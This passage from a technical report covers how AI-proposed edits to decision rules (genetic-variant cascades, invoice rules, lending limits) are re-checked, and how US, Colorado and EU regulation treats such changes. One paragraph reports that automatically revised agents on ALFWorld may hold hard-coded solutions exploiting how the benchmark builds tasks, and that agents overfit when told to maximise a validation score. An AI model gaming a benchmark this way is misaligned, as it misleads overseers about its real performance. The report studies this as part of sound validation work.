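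*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a Google Cloud system of the same name on software that processes invoices. The process starts when an expert looks at a case the software got wrong and explains the problem in ordinary language. A language model then drafts a rule to correct it, and a program checks whether the rule matches that case and which other cases it matches in a sample.

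If the rule matches cases it wasn't meant for, the model narrows it, for example by adding a vendor's name or a range of amounts. The model gets up to three attempts. The expert then sees the rule, with a warning if unintended matches remain, and must approve it before it takes effect. Several people must approve changes to the system's core rules.

| | Meta | Agent Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a new rule | Patterns in labelled data fields | An expert's complaint about one case |
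| Tests before approval | Held-out labels, then shadow mode | The original case and a sample of others |
| Rules that a person must approve | Those that could change the protection of sensitive data | All |
| Likely weakness | A rule's effect on sensitive data may go unrecognised | A rule may be too narrow to correct similar errors |

Agent Gym's approach helps reviewers because judging whether a rule should apply to a particular invoice is much easier than imagining every invoice it might affect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Concrete cases probably help for the same reason.

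But the automatic narrowing can hide the cases an expert most needs to see. Suppose the software rejects an emergency repair because nobody authorised it in advance, and the expert explains that emergencies are exempt. The first draft of the rule also matches four other invoices. The program treats these matches as unintended, so the model limits the rule to one vendor. If the four were also emergency repairs, the first draft was right and the narrower rule leaves four errors uncorrected. The expert could have recognised this immediately, but the program warns the expert only if unintended matches remain after the model's last attempt.

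Like the small batch in a regression gate, the sample may also miss rare side effects. A rule that wrongly matches 1% of invoices has a 37% chance of matching none in a random sample of 100. Before the expert sees a rule, the checks establish that it has the right format, matches the original case and has few or no known side effects in the sample. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues overstate this when they say that their checks guarantee the rule's correctness. The paper reports no study of how well experts judge the rules.

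A better version would show the expert every invoice the first draft of the rule matched, before any narrowing, and ask which of those the software had also got wrong. The model would use the answers to decide whether to narrow the rule. The organisation could also use them as new labelled cases, but the expert should judge each invoice before seeing what the rule would do to it.

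## How much must be checked again after an edit

If an AI system proposes changing one number in a rule set that experts have approved, a cautious organisation would treat the result as a new rule set and repeat every check. Checking only what the edit could affect would take less work. Bouzinier and colleagues lean towards the narrower check. When someone changes a rule in AnFiSA, the software runs the meta-predicate test again. Their workflow also tests each new rule on known variants, but they don't mention repeating that step when they describe later changes. Zha and colleagues are more cautious and want every edit tested on a fixed benchmark, where accuracy may fall by no more than 2 points.

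Expert time limits how much can be checked again after an edit. Rules compiled into code can run on every stored case with little computing time, but if a model proposes an edit every day, nobody will review 62 rules every day.

### The affected region of an edit

In a cascade, the rules alone are enough to work out a limit on the cases whose outcome an edit can change.

Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the conditions in order, and suppose an edit replaces the condition of rule k, Cₖ, with Cₖ′ and changes nothing else. If a rule above k decides a case, the edit makes no difference, because the cascade never reaches rule k. If the case reaches rule k and meets both the old and the new condition, rule k decides it with the same action as before. If it meets neither, it moves on to the same later rules and gets the same answer from them. The outcome can therefore change only if:

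¬C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cₖ₋₁ ∧ (Cₖ ⊕ Cₖ′)

The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. Other edits have similar limits.

| Edit | Affected region, among cases that no earlier rule decides |
|---|---|
| Change a condition | Exactly one of the old and new conditions holds |
| Change an action | The rule's condition holds |
| Add or delete a rule | That rule's condition holds |
| Swap two neighbouring rules | Both conditions hold, and the actions differ |

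A case inside the region may still keep its outcome, because a later rule can happen to assign the same action.

### Lowering the frequency cut-off

Suppose an AI system proposes lowering the cut-off in rule 1 of the teaching cascade from 0.01 to 0.001. No rule comes before rule 1, so the affected region is every variant with a frequency above 0.001 and up to 0.01. The counts below are invented and assume a laboratory with 100,000 stored variants.

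| gnomAD frequency | Variants | Rule 2 includes | Rule 3 includes | Rule 4 includes | Included after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | 6,000 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.001 or below | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 150 | 200 |

The edit removes 60 variants from the shortlist. The default already excluded the other 5,940 variants in the region, so the edit changes only which rule excludes them. A geneticist can look at all 60, starting with the five that rule 3 included because ClinVar lists them as pathogenic.

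This test is better than a general one and takes less work. A random sample of 300 of the 100,000 variants would have an 84% chance of missing all 60, so the edit would probably look harmless.

Earlier rules can reduce the number of cases that must be checked again after an edit to a later rule. In AnFiSA's working protocol, the frequency test comes after a rule that selects any variant flagged by software that looks for new mutations. Lowering the frequency cut-off can't affect those variants, however common they are.

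The proof assumes that the edit changes only one condition, and that each condition depends only on the case's own data. Rules 2 and 3 share a list of loss-of-function effects, so adding a term to that list edits both rules. The last rule in the working protocol, which selected the OBSCN variant, checks for a second variant in the same gene. If the software searches only among the variants left after the earlier rules, lowering the frequency cut-off could remove the second variant. The first would then drop off the shortlist, even if its own frequency was far below the cut-off.

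A simple safeguard is to run both versions of the rules on all stored cases and confirm that outcomes changed only in cases the edit's author expected it to affect.

### Access policies and software tests

People who manage access to computer systems have had this problem for decades. An access-control policy is a set of rules for who may do what to which data. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a program that compares two versions of a policy and summarises the requests whose outcome differs. The paper calls this change-impact analysis. Margrave works on policies in which the first applicable rule determines the outcome, as in a cascade, and on policies in which any "permit" overrides every "deny", or the reverse.

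In one example, a university lets professors assign and view internal and external grades, and lets students receive external grades. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight changes that grant access, and four of them involve external grades, which the new role should not have affected. After a correction, the only changes left involve teaching assistants and internal grades.

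The reviewer doesn't need a formal statement of what the policy should do, which helps because few organisations have one. But somebody still has to interpret the list of changes. When the university later lets professors' families take courses, some of the listed changes involve family members who are also professors. Fisler and colleagues hope a reader would work out from this that a professor's spouse may be a professor too.

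Margrave doesn't handle complex conditions, so a rule with numerical cut-offs needs a solver. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes two searches, one for requests that only the old version allows and one for requests that only the new version allows. If both searches succeed, the paper calls the two policies incomparable. For the frequency edit, the search for newly included variants would find nothing, which would prove that the edit can only shorten the shortlist. The geneticist then only has to check for missed variants.

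AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a toolkit called Cedar Analysis that answers similar questions, such as whether a change grants any new permissions. An empty list of differences is also useful, because a rule that has only been reworded can look as if its effect has changed. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested people on this with two policies that differed in wording but had the same effect.

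Software engineers use related reasoning, called regression test selection, to decide which tests to rerun after a change. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016) states that a program behaves the same in both versions if it executes only unchanged statements. In a cascade, the stored decision traces show which rules each case reached. After an edit to rule 4 of the original cascade, only 9,935 of the 100,000 variants would need rerunning, because rules 1 to 3 decide the rest.

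Stored cases may not cover the whole region, though. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) generate new test requests because handwritten tests often leave parts of a policy untested.

### Effects on the rules below

The proof covers outcomes but not the existing performance figures for the other rules. Before the frequency edit, rule 4 included 195 variants. Suppose 65 of them really cause disease: 5 of the 45 more common ones and 60 of the 150 rarer ones. Rule 4's precision is then 33%. After the edit, the rule receives only the rarer variants, so its precision rises to 40%.

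The edit left rule 4 unchanged, and the rule treats every variant that still reaches it the same way as before. The edit raised the figure from 33% to 40%, but the reverse edit would lower it again. Recalculating the figure is easy if the audit trail records which rule decided each labelled case.

An edit can also disable a later rule. For example, a rule that applies only to frequencies above 0.005 could decide some cases under the old cut-off but none under the new one.

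Two edits together can change a result that neither changes alone. Suppose one edit raises the frequency cut-off to 0.05 and another lowers the REVEL cut-off in rule 4 to 0.5. Take a missense variant with a frequency of 0.02 and a REVEL score of 0.6. With only the first edit, it gets past rule 1 but fails rule 4. With only the second, rule 1 excludes it. With both, rule 4 includes it. Testing each edit separately would therefore show no change for this variant. A joint test like the one Chen and colleagues use for the Alibaba sports system could reveal the change.

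### Points systems and rules in prose

In a points system, changing a criterion's points changes the score of every variant that meets it, because no earlier rule can decide the case first. If a criterion goes from 2 points to 3 and the pass mark is 6, the outcome changes only for variants that meet the criterion and used to score exactly 5, so software can still list them. But if a method recalculates all its weights after each revision, as RLIE does, an edit may affect every case.

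When a language model reads the rules as text and decides the cases itself, an edit to any part of the text can change the answer to any case. Zha and colleagues gave six models the 139 held-out appeals from Trace2Policy, first with no rules and then with the unrefined rules.

| Model | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with unrefined rules | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.4% | 73.2% | +22.8 |
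| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 85.8% | +3.8 |
| MiniMax | 66.2% | 66.9% | +0.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 81.3% | 77.7% | −3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 77.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 74.1% | −8.6 |

The researchers suggest that strong models defer to explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. Judging by the precision and recall they report, adding rules raised the number of appeals Opus wrongly rejected from about 10 to about 24. With the rules, Opus found only about two more of the 32 appeals that auditors had rejected.

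Kimi improved a great deal, but it started far below the 77.0% that approving every appeal would score and was still below it afterwards. GLM-5 doesn't fit the pattern, and its figures are less reliable because it failed to answer about a quarter of cases in these experiments.

The effect of the refined rules varies even for one model. They lowered Opus's accuracy from 82.7% to 77.2% on the 139 appeals, but raised it from 43.8% to 69.8% on the 993 appeals in the main tuning set. The prompts or case data probably differed too, since Opus without rules scored 39 points lower on the main tuning set than on the 139 appeals.

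These comparisons add a whole rule text, so they don't measure which types of case a one-line edit affects. The hearsay revision comes closer, since an instruction about state of mind worsened results on a different category of statement. An edit to rules written in prose therefore requires testing every type of case with the model that will apply the rules. So does replacing the model, even if the rules stay the same.

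### Counting the same evidence twice

REVEL combines several tools, including PolyPhen-2. Suppose a points system gives 2 points for a high REVEL score, and an AI system adds a rule that gives 2 points for a damaging PolyPhen-2 prediction. Each rule uses suitable evidence and may be accurate on its own, but together they give 4 of the 6 points needed for "likely pathogenic", partly by counting the same evidence twice.

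Adding points multiplies odds, which is valid only if the two signals are independent among pathogenic variants and also among benign ones. Suppose each signal is five times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones, and 4.4% of variants are pathogenic to begin with. One signal raises the probability to about 19%. Two independent signals raise it to about 54%, but if the second repeats the first, it stays at about 19%. REVEL and PolyPhen-2 partly repeat each other, and checking either rule alone won't show how much.

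A rule that required both a high REVEL score and a damaging PolyPhen-2 prediction would seem to have two confirmations but would have little more than one. Two separate "include" rules in a cascade don't cause this double counting.

AnFiSA's evidence labels wouldn't reveal the overlap, because they describe each variable separately. If the dictionary also listed the tools used to compute each score, software could search the whole rule set for scores that share a tool. The search could still miss overlap between ClinVar and REVEL, since a laboratory may have relied on REVEL when it classified a variant. The caps in the draft guideline for variants limit the damage from such overlaps but don't detect them.

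### Testing many edits on the same cases

If every edit is tested on the same labelled cases, some of the edits that are kept will be ones that happened to suit those cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. They used half the records to find patterns and held out the other half.

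The simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training half and the held-out half of the data, then combined 500 of the strongest in a simple vote. The vote scored over 63% on the held-out records. Checking each attribute against those records had selected attributes that matched them by luck, even though the check looks like a sensible precaution. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for testing, would not have solved the problem.

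Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the held-out cases. For each query, it compares the score on the training cases with the score on the held-out ones. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, about 4 points in the experiment, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering queries, and the analyst needs new cases.

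The method limits how much information about the held-out cases leaks out. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 1,024 sequences, so they can make a misleading result at most 1,024 times as likely as with fresh cases. Taken literally, the formal guarantee requires more than five million held-out cases to keep 100 answers within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. In the experiment, though, 10,000 were enough to prevent overfitting.

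*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that revise themselves. Its method, REUSE, gives the system only a pass or fail result for each edit. Like SAGE, REUSE counts repairs and breaks, but it requires more evidence in later rounds to account for every possible sequence of earlier decisions.

The number of repairs an edit needs to pass soon becomes large. Suppose there is one edit per round, the overall error limit is 5%, and half of that limit goes to this test. Under the formula, an edit that breaks nothing needs 8 repairs in round 1, 23 in round 10 if three earlier edits have passed, and 57 in round 50 if ten have. Rules with 80% accuracy make only 60 errors on a test set of 300 cases.

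In trials of 200 rounds on a forest-classification data set, up to 20.7% of the edits that other methods accepted were not real improvements. The figure was zero for REUSE, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best. But these trials used test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 cases, far more than most of the rule-writing projects had. The guarantee also requires that the model never have access to the test cases, so the errors used to guide its revisions must come from a separate set.

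Results from small test sets are easy to over-interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a gain of 11.1 points on 81 cases used for revision and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper treats the similar gains as evidence that the improvement is general, but the held-out gain is a net gain of two cases.

Even a test set that nobody has reused can mislead if it has the same quirks as the cases used to make the edits. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automatic revisions to AI agents on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. It attributes 89% of the gain to overfitting, although scores on held-out tasks rose almost as much as scores on the tasks used for revision. The revised agents may contain hard-coded solutions that exploit how the benchmark builds its tasks.

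Short rules are probably less prone to overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), one AI agent develops a strategy using a validation set, and other agents try to reproduce it from a very short prompt without seeing that set. If they succeed, the strategy can't depend on many details of the validation cases. Agents did overfit when told to maximise the validation score at all costs, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. By this reasoning, changing a number from 0.01 to 0.001 carries a small risk of overfitting, less than adding a dozen exceptions with exact thresholds.

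### When the data changes

A rule set may need checking even if nobody has edited it. Over six months, the Alibaba sports system gained three data sources, and more than 100 fields changed. Chen and colleagues report that its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks, although its configuration stayed largely fixed. Users' questions also changed with the sporting calendar, so the data changes explain only part of the drop.

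For rules in code, software can trace the effect of a data update much as it traces an edit. It runs the same rules on the old and new values of every stored case and lists the outcomes that differ, which is possible only if the laboratory has kept the old values. For example, if a new gnomAD release lowers a variant's frequency from 0.0101 to 0.0099, the variant gets past rule 1 for the first time.

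The mix of cases can also change, but this may explain only a small part of a drop in accuracy. The SF Express program was 79.6% accurate on its main tuning set and 74.1% accurate on the 139 appeals. Zha and colleagues note that appeals about insufficient cushioning, which the program handles less well, were seven times as common among the 139 as in the tuning set. But if accuracy on each type of appeal had stayed the same, the new mix would have lowered overall accuracy only to about 79.2%. Most of the drop came from the largest type, packaging disputes, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.8%.

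### Local checks, global checks and full re-validation

For a cascade in code, the scope of each check after a single edit is fairly clear.

| Check | What to check again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Format, evidence types and source | The edited rule, and any rule that shares a changed definition | Each rule passes or fails separately |
| Expert review of outcomes | Cases whose outcome changes | All other cases keep their outcome |
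| Contradictions and unreachable rules | The whole rule set | An edit can disable a later rule |
| Precision of each rule | The edited rule and all later ones | They may receive different cases |
| Double counting | The whole rule set | The overlap may be with any other rule |
| Overall accuracy | The whole rule set, on cases that earlier edits have not used up | Edits can interact, and repeated tests overfit |

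Software can do most of the global checks and can repeat every automatic check after each edit. Experts can then concentrate on the changed outcomes and any overlaps in evidence, so careful checking conflicts less with saving effort than it seems to. Points systems need a wider search for changed outcomes, and rules in prose need a full test after every edit.

Full re-validation means new labelled cases and an expert review of the whole rule set. It is worth the cost when the assumptions behind the local checks no longer hold:

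- Someone restructures the rule set, as in the v11 redesign, or software recalculates all its weights.
- A different model starts reading the rules.
- A data source changes a definition, or an update changes more outcomes than experts can review.
- Accuracy falls on a common type of case that nobody's edit touched.
- An outcome changes outside the predicted region, and nobody can explain it.
- The labelled cases have judged so many edits that no realistic edit could pass a properly corrected test.

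Small edits also add up, so an organisation could require a full review once the edits since the last review have together changed 1% of outcomes. The frequency edit changed 0.06%, so the seventeenth edit of that size would trigger a review if each affected different cases. The organisation could put this limit in a change plan for a regulator to approve in advance.

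## What regulators require when decision logic changes

Whether an organisation may edit its rules without prior approval depends mainly on what the rules decide. The maker of a medical device may need a regulator's approval before it changes a threshold. From January 2027, a lender in Colorado will be able to change one without approval, but it will have to give an explanation to each person it refuses as a result.

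### Planning changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell it. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a version from December 2024. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact.

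Suppose a company sells the teaching cascade for genetic variants as a medical device and expects an AI system to propose new frequency cut-offs for rule 1. The first part of the company's plan might allow any cut-off between 0.001 and 0.01. The second would specify the test variants and the pass mark. In the third, the company would weigh the benefit of a shorter list of variants against the risk of excluding one that causes disease.

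The plan's pass mark matters most. In the earlier invented example, lowering the cut-off to 0.001 removed 60 variants from the shortlist, including five that ClinVar lists as pathogenic. If the plan only requires overall accuracy to stay above some level, the company could probably release this edit without telling the FDA first. The edit fails, and the plan doesn't cover it, if the plan forbids losing any such pathogenic variant.

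A plan also covers only the kinds of change it describes. If the AI system proposed a new rule based on PolyPhen scores, the company would have to apply the ordinary test, which for most devices is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that the guidance is not binding. But a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan loses the exemption the plan gave it.

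It is less clear whether this guidance covers explicit rule sets. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the FDA widened the guidance's title from machine learning to AI in general. However, the FDA takes its definition of AI from a 2020 US statute, which describes systems that build models "through analysis in an automated manner". A cascade that an AI system derived from labelled cases arguably fits that description, but one that geneticists wrote by hand doesn't. The distinction may not matter much. King & Spalding mention a separate FDA draft from August 2024 that applies the same kind of plan to devices without AI, and the federal law behind these plans isn't limited to AI either.

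### Colorado's law and human-written rules

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, treats rules much the same whether a person or an AI system wrote them. It covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs, such as scores or classifications, that help decide something about an individual. The definition doesn't mention learning or AI, so if-then rules that a person wrote decades ago can qualify.

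The law applies if the output materially influences a "consequential decision" in an area such as lending, employment, housing, insurance or public benefits. One exception is for spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. The law doesn't specify whether a spreadsheet "uses" a language model if the model only suggested one of its formulas.

The Act also covers health care, but exempts much of it. Its main duties don't apply to medical devices overseen by the FDA, or to most decisions by health-care organisations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA, so a cascade for genetic variants would usually fall outside the Act. Insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business.

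The Act defines a "material update" as a new version of the software, including a change to default settings, that the developer should know is likely to have a material effect on the outputs or the intended use. A new cut-off that changes who gets a loan would normally be a material update, even if the developer calls it a bug fix. The developer must tell the businesses that use its software about material updates within a reasonable time, and must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years.

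The Act's duties on updates have a large gap. They don't apply to a business that develops rules only for its own use, because the Act doesn't count it as a "developer". Such a business must still keep records showing that it complied with the law, but the Act says only that these "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. A lender that writes its own rules could therefore change a cut-off without a clear legal duty to record the old one. Anyone who sells rules must give notice of a material update, but nobody has to test the update or get it approved.

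### When an output counts as influencing a decision

To influence a decision materially, an output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If software rejects an application without human review, its output clearly meets both conditions. It is harder to tell when a person sees the output and then decides.

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on this in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on recruitment, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume material influence if the software produces something like a score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

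- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had the necessary expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the decision differed from the output also helps rebut the presumption. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review, but can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

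The adopted test resembles one of two options in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August. Under that option, the test was whether the decision-maker had independently reviewed other information. The other option would have accepted evidence that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Staney's account of the adopted list doesn't mention such a record. If the list does omit it, that is unfortunate, because deciding first helps against automation bias.

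The presumption concerns outputs about individuals, so it doesn't fit an AI system's proposal to change a cut-off for everyone well. The August draft included output that "sets a threshold", but only if the output pertained to the person in question. In most cases, the output to examine will be what the revised rule set produces for each applicant.

#### What is in force

In December 2026, the attorney general's powers to make rules are in force, but the duties on businesses do not start until 1 January 2027 and apply to decisions made from that date. Staney reports that the adopted rules are not yet final, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI originally sued over the law that this one replaced, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

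Enforcement may be light even after that. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and until 2030 businesses will usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. In its budget for the Act, the legislature assumes that the department needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He notes that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions.

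California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but have a narrower scope. They cover software only if it replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules don't apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, having such a reviewer is only evidence that can help rebut a presumption.

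### The EU AI Act

Whether the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers a rule depends heavily on where the rule came from. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A benefits rule that officials wrote and programmers turned into code is therefore not AI under the Act. The text includes systems that derive a model from data, so a rule set that software learned from labelled cases probably counts as AI, even if anyone can read it.

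A machine-proposed edit to a human-written rule falls between the two. If a model works out a new cut-off from past cases and an official approves it, people no longer defined the rules entirely by themselves, but the finished program still only compares numbers. The Act's wording leaves open the possibility that one such edit could bring an old rule set under the Act, though that would be odd.

The Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to undergo a conformity assessment before use. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements and was not foreseen in the original assessment. As with the FDA's plans, a developer benefits from describing likely changes at the start. But developers of creditworthiness systems carry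 out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to agree to the plan.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months. The technical documentation, which has to describe relevant changes to the system, must be kept for ten years. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also requires the system's design to enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

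Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit assessment. A lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### One new cut-off under two laws

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income. An AI system studies past loans and proposes lowering the limit to 36%. Each year, 1,500 applicants fall between the two limits and would receive a loan under the 40% limit. The lender wrote its own software, which applies the limit automatically.

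| Question | Colorado | EU AI Act, once its duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the rule set? | Yes, whoever wrote it | Probably, if software derived the rules from data; unclear if a model proposed only this cut-off |
| Does anyone have to approve the edit? | No | No outside body, but the lender must repeat its own assessment if the modification is substantial |
| Must the lender record the change? | Not explicitly | Yes, in the technical documentation if the change is relevant |
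| What can a refused applicant get? | A notice, correction of wrong data and possibly a human review | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In Colorado, the lender has 30 days to send each of the 1,500 applicants a notice describing the decision and the software's role in it. The notice the lender already sends under federal credit law is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires. Under the August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), "internal standards or policies" was not a sufficient reason for a refusal, but "credit score and length of employment" was. By that standard, the lender could tell applicants that their debt payments were too high for their income without adding that they would have qualified the month before.

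An applicant can ask for the software's version number, but can't tell from it whether the software has changed without knowing the previous number. The right to correct personal data helps if the lender recorded the wrong income, but not if the recorded income is right and the applicant's complaint is about the 36%.

That person can ask for a human review, which the lender must offer if it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the refusal, and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply accept the software's answer. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the lender 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and prohibit AI from assisting. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider the rule that produced the refusal. If 5% of the 1,500 asked for a review and the reviewers overturned all 75 refusals, the other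 1,425 would stand, and the rule would keep refusing similar applicants the following year.

Under the EU Act, the main question is whether the edit is a substantial modification. If the lender's original assessment covered any limit between 35% and 45%, the edit is not substantial, provided the intended purpose stays the same. If it didn't, the lender has to work out whether the edit affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate. The lender has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't. Unlike in Colorado, a lender that writes the software for its own use still has a developer's duties.

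### Banks and model risk

A bank that made this edit would also answer to its financial supervisor, which may treat the rule set as a model whose errors could cause losses. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, has a new guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that these firms had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. But the guideline's definition of a model also includes methods based on judgement, so a rule set that experts wrote by hand could qualify.

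In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued the best-known US supervisory guidance. They asked banks to check whether a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance was not a regulation, and a bank should check whether the agencies have since replaced it.

Comparing predictions with outcomes would be difficult for the new debt limit, because once the lender refuses everyone above 36%, it no longer learns how many of them would have repaid. Even if 95% of the 1,500 would have repaid, the lender's records would not show it. To find out, the lender would have to keep lending to a random sample of them for a while.

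### Whether the law asks for the right kind of evidence

None of these regimes has an equivalent of AnFiSA's meta-predicates, which specify the type of evidence a rule must use. They mostly require good performance, records and human oversight. The "primary evidence" that Colorado's Act requires a reviewer to consider is the evidence about the applicant, not the grounds for the rule.

Colorado's notices could still expose the use of unsuitable evidence. In one example from the August draft, an employer rejects a job applicant because of socioeconomic status, which it inferred from the applicant's work history and location. The notice must identify the inference and the data behind it, whereas someone reading the employer's rule might see only a test of location. But the applicant receives the notice after being rejected and may not know how to interpret it.

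Discrimination law comes closer to banning a type of evidence. Colorado's Act confirms that developers and users of the software can be liable for unlawful discrimination, whether or not they met the Act's other requirements. This liability works somewhat like the exclusion constraints that AnFiSA's developers plan, except that a court applies it to decisions that have already harmed someone. Discrimination law also covers only protected characteristics, so a rule that relied on an irrelevant measurement, such as the quality of a DNA reading, would break the law only if the measurement disadvantaged a protected group.

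The EU Act has the most relevant wording. It requires developers of high-risk systems trained on data to examine their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". An honest examination would show that sequencing quality measures the machine, not the disease. The duty concerns the data sets, though, and doesn't require a particular type of evidence for a particular conclusion. The 2011 US guidance also lets an examiner who asks whether a model is conceptually sound object to a variable that has no sensible connection with the outcome. Both depend on someone noticing the problem, and neither provides a test that software can run on each edit.

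The FDA's plans allow such a test because the manufacturer proposes how to validate its own changes. A company could list evidence types in its plan and exclude any edit that changes them. An AI system could then move a frequency cut-off within the agreed range. But if it replaced a clinical finding with a PolyPhen score, the plan would not cover the edit, even if accuracy improved. The company would then have to consider whether it needed a new submission.
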